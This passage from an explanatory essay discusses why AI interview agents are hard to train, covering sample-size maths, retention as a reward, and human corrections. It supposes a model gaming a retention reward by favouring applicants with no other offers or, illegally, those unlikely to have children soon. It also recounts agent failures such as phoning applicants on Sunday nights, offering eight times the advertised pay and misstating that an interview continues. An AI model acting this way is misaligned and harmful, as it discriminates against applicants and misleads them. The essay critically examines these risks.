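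The fixed list lets an employer check every question for legality before anyone hears it. But like PSG's guide, it narrows the job. The selector could have asked the salon owner what Dana checks before she says yes to a caller only if someone had already thought of that question.

### Why HR is hard to practise

Du and colleagues knew which of their simulated people had the skill, but an employer has to wait to see how a new hire turns out. That outcome depends on much besides the interview, such as the employee's manager, commute and health.

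This noise makes learning expensive. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new way of interviewing raises the share of recruits who stay for a month from 82%, roughly the figure at PSG, to 85%. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two versions, each version needs about

$$n\approx\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{d^2}=\frac{15.7\times 0.138}{0.03^2}\approx 2{,}400$$

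recruits, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. At PSG about 6.6% of the applications in the AI group led to someone starting work, so each version would need some 36,000 applications. That is nearly the whole AI group in the experiment, and it would settle one question about one change. A firm that hires ten people a year could never train an interviewer on its own results.

Retention is also a questionable reward. A model could raise it by favouring applicants who have no other offers, but they aren't necessarily good employees. It could also learn to favour applicants who seem, from small hints, unlikely to have children soon, which would be illegal in many countries. Recruiters' ratings arrive much faster, but a model trained on them learns to match recruiters' preferences, including any unfair ones.

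These problems are much smaller for an interviewer's conduct. Any competent recruiter could see at once that an agent shouldn't phone an applicant on a Sunday night, offer eight times the advertised pay or say that the interview is still going on when it has run out of questions, and could say what it should have done instead. DAgger needs this kind of correction and no outcome data, so a company could use something like it for most of the failures at HurumoAI. Choosing among applicants would still be difficult, because even experienced recruiters disagree about whom to choose.

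Corrections take time, especially for edge cases. If 5% of calls are unusual, as in the imaginary phone agent's job, a recruiter who wants to correct 500 unusual calls has to listen to about 10,000 calls. At 15 minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, well over a year's work. Software could pick out calls that look odd, but it would miss those in which the agent sounded confident but was wrong.

Simulated applicants could provide unusual cases much faster, and a developer could make them whisper, contradict themselves or claim to be the chief executive. But they would only behave in the unusual ways their designers thought of. Ratliff's practice interview exposed the salary offer, but he didn't think to test an applicant who just said hello.
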